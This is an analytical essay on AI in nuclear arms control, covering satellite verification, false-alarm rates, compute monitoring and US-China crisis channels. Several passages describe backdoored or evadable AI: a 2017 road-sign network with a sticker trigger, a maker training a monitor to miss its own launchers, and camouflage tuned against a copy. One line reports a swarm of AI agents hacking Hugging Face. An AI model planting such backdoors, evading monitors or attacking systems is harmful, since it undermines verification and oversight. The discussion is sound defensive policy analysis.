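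A state can react dangerously long before its missiles are vulnerable. Horowitz argues that the less confidence a government has in its second-strike force, the more likely it is to use AI in risky ways. It might automate its early-warning system, or arrange for missiles to launch if an attack kills its leaders. He names North Korea and Pakistan as countries that might be tempted. He also thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers could come from the weakness of its conventional forces. American officials have more confidence in their second-strike force, and they have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI in these ways.

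Horowitz says the coming years will test this prediction. Militaries have strong reasons to keep control of their nuclear weapons, and they know that algorithms can fail. But the Soviet Union's partly automatic Perimeter system suggests that fear of a surprise attack can outweigh this caution. A country that uses AI to find its rival's missiles could therefore make the rival more likely to launch them by mistake.

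### How fear of spying leads to demands for more access

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley recounts that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to go and look, but every visit also offered a chance to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They never resolved these differences, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

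Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. If seismographs recorded 70 unexplained tremors a year and five were secret tests, three inspections of randomly chosen tremors would have about a 20 per cent chance of including at least one test, and seven would have about a 42 per cent chance. Seismology can help supply such figures, but it can't determine whether a 20 per cent risk of exposure would deter Moscow, or how much doubt Washington should accept.

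Politicians can also use technical doubts to block an agreement. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any chance of it ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and the consequences of being caught.

Daley thinks an agreement on AI could get stuck in the same way. He imagines the United States and China promising to declare any very large training run in advance. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, so the other government is less certain that the first is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the second country use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the first government fear spying more.

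AI could make each step worse. An AI system might use records of a laboratory's chip use to work out how often the laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can also store the records and analyse them years later with a better system. The watched government has to consider what future AI might find in anything it hands over today, so it has reason to hand over less. Daley concludes that a better monitoring tool can make agreement harder.

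The superpowers escaped this cycle in the 1980s, when they negotiated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. Then American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in American factories, including stealth technology, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military power. Both sides accepted a narrower system that might miss some violations. A government can become more reasonable when it must accept the same inspections it demands of others, but only if it has something of its own to hide.

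### Separating proof of compliance from other secrets

Daley calls his remedy "filterability". Monitors should be able to learn whether a state is complying without learning anything else, and the state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. A promise that inspectors will ignore whatever else they see is not enough.

The missile treaty came close to this at one Soviet factory, where a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Researchers are working on similar methods for nuclear warheads. In one approach, called a zero-knowledge proof, an inspector can confirm that two objects are the same without learning their physical characteristics.

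AI makes the separation harder to prove, because neither side can easily see what a system has learned from its data. Vaynman recommends that rivals build monitoring software together from the beginning, so that both understand its limits. A neutral organisation could also do the monitoring and report only whether each side was complying. Each government would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated the organisation, and many would doubt this after the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq.

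Daley does not claim that filterability would solve the problem. He cites recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such methods would withstand a determined state. He also wants experts from both sides to test ways of cheating before negotiations begin, so that opponents can't present each one as a new discovery. Scientists did similar work for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it took two decades.

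Filtering what a monitoring system reveals would also do little to protect mobile missiles. Two governments could build a system that counted each other's launchers, reported only the total and deleted the locations. But each could still search for the launchers with its own satellites and AI, and no agreed safeguard can limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. A state would have much less reason to worry about this if it also had missiles its rival could not find, such as those on submarines.

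## Using AI to verify what a rival is doing

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It also allowed each side 18 inspections a year and required both to exchange data on their forces every six months. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so most of this information stopped three years before the treaty expired. Each government now has to judge the other's arsenal mainly from its own satellites and other intelligence.

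Little has replaced New START. Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits for another year, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In February, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a successor were overdue, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). In November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The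 Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Russia and the United States both have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now. Morić and Korda (2025) estimate in *Inspections without Inspectors* that each country could possibly double its deployed warheads within a few years. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva blamed the treaty's end on an American readiness to use this spare capacity. Without inspections, neither country can easily tell whether the other has started adding warheads.

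### Satellites in place of inspectors

Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, propose filling the gap with what they call cooperative technical means. In the 1970s the superpowers checked their first missile limits with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and sensors. The watched state only had to not interfere. With cooperative technical means, it also helps by exposing its weapons to satellites at agreed times. Under their proposal, the United States and Russia would keep the New START limits and resume exchanging data, but do without the inspectors that Russia no longer admits. The agreement could be informal, which would avoid a difficult ratification.

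Satellites and other intelligence can reveal large violations without this help. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended New START, the State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The extra measures are mainly for detecting smaller violations.

AI has the clearest role at air bases. Synthetic aperture radar satellites send out microwave pulses and measure the echoes, so they can produce images at night and through cloud. An algorithm would compare these images over time, pick out the aircraft, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to the base. Remote inspectors would then read a code painted on each bomber and check in a shared database whether its owner had declared it at that base.

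Morić and Korda illustrate the detection step with 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. They argue from examples like this rather than measured error rates. One air base can show that the method works, but not how often the algorithm would miss a bomber or mistake another aircraft for one.

The painted codes may matter more than the algorithm. American B-52s that can carry nuclear weapons differ from those that can't by a small fin on each side of the fuselage, about 30 centimetres long. Each fin takes up a single pixel in the best widely available commercial images, so better software can do little to tell the aircraft apart. A cooperative owner can solve the problem by painting codes on them.

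For missile silos, the inspecting country would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed. It is uncertain whether commercial satellites could tell a loaded silo from an empty one. Morić and Korda show a commercial image of open launch tubes on a submarine in which five bumps could be either missile canisters or protective seals. Military satellites can capture finer detail. In August 2019 Trump posted a classified photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and outside analysts worked out that the satellite could distinguish details of 10 centimetres or less.

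A country could put an inflatable dummy in a silo to make it look loaded, or a cover to make it look empty. To counter this, Morić and Korda suggest lighting the inside, painting the missile in distinctive colours and placing radar reflectors in empty silos. Watching for loading may be more practical. Loading a large Russian SS-18 missile takes about 12 hours and needs cranes, special vehicles and guards, which even fairly coarse images can show. AI could help search frequent images of hundreds of silos for this activity. A country that was cheating might pass off one loading operation as maintenance, but dozens would look suspicious.

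Counting warheads is harder. Under New START, inspectors counted the bumps under a cover on the front of a missile. Each bump was a re-entry vehicle, the cone that protects a warhead on its way down. Morić and Korda propose that the host country expose the cones to a satellite instead. A satellite could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so this would give only an upper limit on the number of warheads on the displayed missile. Alternatively, the two governments could agree to count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, as New START did when it counted each bomber as one warhead.

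Lorry-mounted launchers bring back the trade-off between transparency and security, because markings that help a rival count them could also help it follow them. The host could limit this risk by marking the launchers at their base and removing the markings before they go on patrol. In *Advances in Earth Observation Capabilities and their Impact on Nuclear Stability*, Morić warned that more visibility from space could set off a nuclear arms race without accompanying arms control.

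### What an alarm means

Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 satellite images of a rival's bases, one of which shows a violation. The system detects 99 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of innocent images. It will almost certainly flag the violation, but it will also flag about ten of the 999 innocent images, so each alarm has only a 9 per cent chance of being real.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When violations are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. To make true and false alarms equally common in this example, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent, and the system would then probably miss more violations.

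A frightened government that believes one image in twenty shows a violation would put the chance that the same alarm is real at 84 per cent. Eleven alarms in a month may also look like a pattern, especially to officials who already expect the worst.

In principle, the government could correct this mistake by counting alarms, but only if it knows the system's false-alarm rate. At the rate measured in testing, the system would raise about 59 alarms if one image in twenty showed a violation, rather than 11. That rate may not hold over a rival's territory, where the weather, camouflage and vehicles differ from those in the tests. If the real rate were 5 per cent, an honest rival would set off about 50 alarms, close to the 59 the government would expect from a violator.

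Human review removes many of the errors. Göttsche and Glaser (2021), in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament*, describe using software to flag changes at a nuclear site and analysts to examine them. If the analysts dismiss nine out of ten false alarms and keep 95 per cent of real alarms, an alarm they keep has a nearly even chance of being real. A second check with the same error rates, perhaps using a sharper photograph, would raise that chance to about 90 per cent.

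These figures assume mistakes are independent, but a tarpaulin that misleads analysts in one picture may mislead them in the next. Analysts also have to be willing to overrule the software, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer over contrary evidence) makes that less likely.

The government can also ask its rival for an explanation. New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission for such questions, and Morić and Korda want a similar body for the agreement they propose. They point out that even on-site inspections rarely uncovered direct violations, and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of cheating. An honest rival asked about strange vehicles near a silo can open the silo door when the next satellite passes over.

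In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should raise such doubts early and, where possible, in private, because public accusations tend to harden into fixed policies. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and their commission failed to settle the dispute.

Commercial satellites make privacy difficult. Morić and Korda see it as an advantage that a government could publish commercial images of a violation without exposing its own satellites. But anyone else can buy the images. In 2021, independent analysts correctly identified hundreds of new missile silos in northern China within about two months. If many more people run detection software over the same bases, some will publish false alarms before the two governments can talk.

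### Proving restraint unasked

All of these measures need a willing partner. *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 UNIDIR report by Patton and Podvig, considers what a state could do alone. In "demonstrative verification", a state announces a limit on its own forces, publishes a procedure for checking it, and follows the procedure where anyone can watch.

In their main example, a state with 300 missile silos promises to put missiles in no more than 100 of them. It publishes a list of all its silos and draws up a secret list of 200 that are empty. For each entry on the secret list, it publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the entry. If the entry also contains secret random text, nobody can work backwards from the hash to the silo. The state can't quietly change the entry later, because the hash would no longer match.

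Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks an entry from the list. Patton and Podvig suggest the EuroMillions lottery, or a University of Chile service that uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. The state then reveals which silo the entry refers to and opens it the next day. Patton and Podvig think a day is too short to remove a missile, but they also estimate that each of the two stages of removal takes several hours, so a shorter interval would be safer.

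If the state secretly had 150 missiles, 50 of the silos on its "empty" list would be loaded, so each draw would have a one in four chance of picking a loaded silo. The chance of exposure would reach 68 per cent after two years and 94 per cent after five. The state could avoid exposure by unloading 50 missiles before every draw and reloading them afterwards, but satellites would very probably detect 100 such operations every six months. The demonstration is therefore a costly signal, since a state with too many missiles would struggle to imitate it.

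A state may be able to show that a silo is empty by leaving its door open for days, even if observers cannot see to the bottom. Missiles and warheads need a controlled environment, so a state would be very unlikely to leave one exposed for that long. The state could also livestream the opening and paint a pattern on the ground beside the silo, so that satellite photographs could later confirm the location.

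A similar method could show that nuclear weapons have stayed in storage. During a crisis, a state could place heavy blocks with metal reflectors in front of its storage bunkers. Radar satellites might detect whether anyone had moved the blocks, even by a few millimetres. Radar can measure slow ground movements this precisely, but there is much less evidence that it can detect someone moving a small object and putting it back. Patton and Podvig therefore propose field experiments. If the method works, AI could help by checking each new image for changes.

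Independent experts estimated in 2025 that China had built about 350 missile silos and loaded only around 30. Opening a few empty ones could ease American fears of a very rapid build-up, and China could declare a ceiling without revealing how many missiles it had. American planners could still object that China might fill the empty silos later. The demonstration would also need little AI, because a person can see from a photograph whether a silo door is open.

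### Checks on AI development

Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show what the chips inside are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how governments could enforce rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. One such rule might require developers, before releasing a model widely, to test whether it would help people build weapons of mass destruction.

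Inspectors would check that a state's declared computing was what the state said it was, and would look for undeclared computing in both known and hidden data centres. Both tasks require an account of how many chips the state has and what they have been used for.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which could supply 900,000 chip-days of work over 90 days. If power meters suggest that the chips were busy throughout, but the declared projects account for only 600,000 chip-days, the owner has to explain the remaining third. But if the meter estimate could be wrong by 10 per cent, 1,000 chips could work on a secret project for all 90 days without creating a gap larger than the margin of error.

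*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of checks, which could back each other up if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of the software it runs | Versions exist, but not secure enough against a hostile state |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Technical and security problems unsolved |
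| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much computing took place, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and inspectors need their own secure computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to use, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Tried in other fields, effectiveness unclear |
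| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but hard for others to check |

Chip records depend on hardware attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of what it is and what software it is running. The rival has to believe that the chip's maker left no hidden way to falsify this evidence. China would have good reason to worry about this with American chips, as would the United States with Chinese chips. One proposed remedy is to scan chips and compare their layout with the published design, but how to do this reliably is still a research problem.

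For the next few years, governments would have to rely mainly on people. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be about 88 per cent. But their failures might not be independent, because a security service that frightened staff into silence would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

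### Why a rival would believe the model

Neither Washington nor Moscow appears to have responded to Morić and Korda's proposal, but Trump has publicly backed using AI for verification. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to police the ban on biological weapons, as Fluegel reported in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025). The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) criticised the announcement, which took less than two minutes, as lacking substance. Biotechnology is also one of the hardest technologies to inspect.

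Older verification equipment was easier to trust. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that experts from any country can test against agreed standards. They find no equivalent for judging whether a military AI system is dangerous, and the same difficulty arises when AI does the monitoring.

An image-recognition model learns from examples that people have labelled, so whoever chooses the examples influences what it can recognise. A model trained on pictures of Russian bases in summer may do badly in snow. The maker of a monitoring model could also train it to miss the maker's own launchers. In 2017, researchers at New York University demonstrated the method with a neural network that read road signs normally but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a particular sticker.

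A rival has little reason to trust a model that its maker keeps secret. Giving the rival a copy to examine would reduce this suspicion, but the rival could then test camouflage against the copy in private until it found a pattern that hid a launcher from the model.

In many cases, the two governments can avoid this choice by sharing images instead of a model. Each can run its own software on the same images, and a person can look at anything the software flags, so nobody has to trust the program that raised the alarm.

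Missed violations are harder to detect, because nobody looks at the images that the software passes over. Joint tests of any common model should therefore concentrate on misses. Each government could prepare secret test images with hidden launchers, decoys and bad weather. If the model found every launcher in 300 images, its makers could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than about 1 per cent of launchers in similar images. They would know much less about how well it would find launchers that a rival had hidden with new camouflage.

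The best precedent for this kind of joint work is the Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 to study how countries could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Its members included seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. They designed a worldwide network for exchanging earthquake data and tried it out in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. Earlier talks on a complete test ban had failed, but by the time negotiations on the present treaty began in 1994, the experts had worked out much of the monitoring system the treaty would use.

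Governments could trust the system partly because they received the data from its stations and could analyse it themselves. Its data centre also reports where and when the ground shook, but leaves governments to judge whether the cause was a nuclear test. An AI monitor could likewise report an unexplained vehicle beside a silo without accusing anyone of a violation.

Patton and Podvig mention a proposal for a similar group on nuclear disarmament, which the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee supported in 2024. Such a group could collect images that every member accepted and use them to test competing models. It would have to work faster than its predecessor, because an AI model can be out of date within months, whereas seismometers changed slowly over those two decades. The experts would therefore do better to agree on how to test models than to approve a particular one.

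Even twenty years of joint work did not end disputes over nuclear tests. In 2026 the United States accused China of resuming them, and officials from both countries met quietly to discuss the allegation, according to the Arms Control Association. The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such questions, but governments cannot use them because the treaty has never entered into force.

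## Using AI to communicate in a crisis

When monitoring turns up something alarming, such as strange vehicles beside a missile silo, one government has to ask the other for an explanation. In a crisis it may have only minutes before someone opens fire. Officials draft the message, show that it is genuine and send it. The other government translates it, works out what it means and replies. AI could speed up or corrupt almost every step.

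### Writing, translating and reading the message

People who draft a warning know what they mean, so they easily miss how a frightened reader might take it. When Kosygin told Johnson in 1967 that the Soviet Union might take military action, he didn't say against whom. A language model could list the worst meanings a suspicious general in the other capital might take from a draft. The drafter could then add a place, a time limit or the name of a unit.

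The evidence that AI can improve wording comes from ordinary arguments. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) had more than 1,500 Americans who disagreed about gun control chat online in pairs. In some pairs, a language model suggested more considerate ways for one partner to word messages before sending them. The other partner rated the conversation more highly, but the participants' views on guns didn't change much.

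Vague wording is sometimes deliberate. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed at a Chinese base without permission. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and demanded an apology, which Washington did not think it owed. The American ambassador signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the death and for the unauthorised landing. Chinese state media translated this with a phrase that readers could take as an apology, while American officials told the American public that it wasn't one. A program that flagged "very sorry" as ambiguous would have been correct, but replacing the phrase with a clearer one would have removed the wording that secured the crew's release.

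AI can now translate a letter between rival governments in seconds. Its mistakes are hard to spot because the translation reads smoothly even if the program has dropped a "not" or turned a condition into a promise. Two unrelated systems could translate the same text, and a human linguist could check every difference. The original should also remain the official version, as it does on the Moscow-Washington hotline, where each government writes in its own language.

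A linguist is still useful because a literal translation can mislead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that the White House now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". If an American alert about an "SI incident" were translated literally into Chinese, it might suggest that a machine far cleverer than any human had escaped control, even if the problem was only a faulty chatbot.

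Readers also look for clues in the style of a message. In October 1962 Kennedy received two letters from Khrushchev in two days. The first was long and emotional, and offered to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The second was stiffer and also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers thought the first sounded more like Khrushchev. Kennedy answered that one publicly, while his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would go too. If an AI editor had given both letters the same calm tone, the advisers would have lost this clue.

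Suspicion that someone is using AI to communicate can itself do harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) studied people who chatted using suggested replies. The suggestions made conversations faster and friendlier, and partners saw each other as more cooperative. But people who thought their partner was using the suggestions judged that partner more harshly. A leader who receives a warm message from a rival may likewise wonder whether the rival wrote any of it.

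### Proving who sent it

In November 2008, while Pakistani militants were attacking Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice eventually reached the real minister, who denied making the call.

That hoaxer needed only a convincing manner, but hoaxers can now also use AI to copy a person's voice and face. In June 2023 hackers got Russian stations near the Ukrainian border to broadcast a fake speech by Vladimir Putin announcing martial law and a general mobilisation. In 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that someone had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers.

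On an official line, the sender can attach a digital signature, so the receiver doesn't have to judge whether a voice sounds right. The sender's computer calculates the signature from the text and a secret key. The receiver checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one letter. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the text, but not that the text is true or that the president, rather than a mutinous general, had the key.

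Forgeries are more dangerous outside official channels. If a fake video showed Xi Jinping ordering a blockade of Taiwan, American leaders would see it on television along with everyone else. Beijing could send a signed denial, but a government that really was preparing a blockade would deny it too. Forgery also makes genuine evidence easier to dismiss, because a leader caught on tape can claim the tape is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend".

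### Keeping the line open

A cyberattack, a cut cable or a nuclear explosion could disable a hotline when leaders most need it. The CATALINK project at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, aims to build a communications system that could survive such damage. Its designers have proposed giving the leaders of many countries simple devices that would send short text messages over a network with several independent routes. If each of three routes had a 70 per cent chance of working after an attack, and the failures were unrelated, at least one would work about 97 per cent of the time.

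AI could help a crisis network like CATALINK find a working route, but it might also make the network harder to trust. CATALINK's designers want to use open-source technology so that engineers from rival countries can check the devices for hidden access, and those engineers could not check a large neural network in the same way. CATALINK is also still a proposal, and its main difficulty may be persuading leaders to use it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), IST's own commentary on the September 2026 summit, argues that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking.

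### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had a telephone line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After the 2001 collision, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get through to Chinese officials.

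In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day. The telephone link was working, but China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

The China scholar Carla Freeman, quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), partly blames the Chinese hierarchy for delays in crisis communication. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Junior officers cannot speak for themselves in the meantime. If Beijing takes two days to decide, and translating the message and the reply takes an hour, instant translation would shorten the exchange by about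 2 per cent.

Beijing also has a strategic reason to be wary of crisis lines. Chinese officials and scholars have compared them to seat belts that encourage a speeding driver. They think American surveillance flights near China's coast cause the danger, and that a hotline would embolden the United States to fly more of them by making accidents less serious.

Suppose the United States flies 50 risky spy missions a year off China's coast, each with a 1 per cent chance of an accident, and one accident in five leads to fighting. That means one fight every ten years on average. If a good hotline halved the chance that an accident led to fighting, there would be one every twenty years. But if the Americans felt safer and doubled their flights, the risk would return to its old level, and China would face twice as many spy missions.

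This argument holds only if the hotline affects how often the Americans fly, and there is little sign that it does. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, but American surveillance flights continued. Washington seems to fly for the intelligence, whether or not Beijing answers the hotline. The suspension also showed that Beijing cuts off contact between the two militaries when it is angry, which makes a hotline least dependable in a crisis over Taiwan.

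### The channel for AI incidents

The channel that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 is for warnings about AI systems that go wrong. People would send and answer the warnings, and neither government has mentioned using AI to run the channel. It would therefore offer reassurance about AI, but that reassurance would not be AI-mediated.

Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok. On 20 September the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

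After the Washington summit later that week, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text contained the same commitments but called the technology AI and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Its use of "AI" seems at odds with *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), which reported that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

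China's foreign ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their militaries and communicating better during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement gave few details. For a collision like the one in 2001, this memorandum could matter more than the AI channel.

Lonergan suggests judging the AI arrangements as confidence-building measures, by whether they reduce secrecy and make accidents less likely to escalate. Bessent described their purpose in similar terms when he said that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". Lonergan argues that critics should not judge the arrangements as arms control, a standard they would fail at once because they put no limits on what either country can build and leave the balance of AI power as it was.

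Even as a confidence-building measure, the channel lacks the details that made earlier measures useful. Under the Stockholm rules, states knew exactly which exercises they had to announce, so a missing announcement was informative. Stan points out that the American fact sheet does not define an AI incident. Silence on the channel will mean very little until the governments agree on a definition.

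The United States and China may also have different concerns. Lonergan notes that China considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might want a warning if an American model were spreading political messages in China, but Washington would probably not consider that an incident.

In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that act on their own, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the swarm had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have wanted to know at once whether the American government had ordered the attack. OpenAI would probably have known more than the White House. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that one weakness of the proposed system was that it left out private companies.

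It is also unclear who would answer an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen next. The Treasury has led the talks for the United States, so a warning about a military system could reach officials who usually deal with tariffs. China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for AI in national security.

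Chinese officials knew the September agreement was incomplete. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes a person involved in the negotiations as saying time had been short and specific problems would wait until November. According to the commentary, the two sides first had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They then had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen to a government that failed to report one.

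### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips.

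Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Afterwards Trump told NBC that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a button when prompted.

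The leaders' conversation does not seem to have been the promised dialogue. On 24 November the Chinese outlet Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the two countries should discuss next, with a caption that still described the dialogue as due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session or any rules for the incident channel by early December. Officials may have met quietly, but a rule about when to send an alert is of little use unless those who must follow it know about it.

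The two leaders also want different things from the talks. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An incident channel could survive this disagreement because it would set no rules for AI, but reporting deadlines with penalties probably could not.

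### Proposals from experts on both sides

Shortly before the September summit, two members of a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing published more detailed ideas. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wanted to explicitly ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the term for very different levels of automation.

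Jiang's proposed military hotline on AI incidents is meant for spirals in which one country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, the other country mistakes the response for an attack, and its software counterattacks before anyone understands what happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. AsiaOne reported in September that neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas.

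A government that launched a cyberattack on purpose could also call it an accident. The victim can partly test this claim by seeing whether the intrusion stops, since a government that still controls the software can shut it down. If the government has lost control of the software, it can give the victim the technical details needed to block it. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to share those details because they would help the victim defend itself against future attacks. An alert that includes them is therefore much more convincing than an apology.

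Other proposals start with less sensitive subjects. Tsinghua University's centre for international security, CISS, suggests beginning with criminals and terrorists who might misuse AI, since neither government wants to help them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts meet regularly to exchange information without bargaining over it, and that red lines be left for later. This should be easier to start than Jiang's bans, but it would do less to stop an automated exchange of cyberattacks in the meantime.

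Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that draws on the maritime safety talks the two militaries have held since 1998. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Regular meetings give officials someone to call, but the other side can still refuse to answer. China suspended the maritime talks, among others, in 2022, and they resumed only in 2024.

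### AI as a mediator

Human mediators often work by drafting. At Camp David in 1978, American officials took a single text between Egypt and Israel, revising it through about 23 versions before both sides accepted it. A language model could write each new version in seconds. Several experiments have tested whether people will accept text written by language models.

The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. British participants in small groups privately wrote their opinions on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to pick a statement, then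 revised it after the members criticised it.

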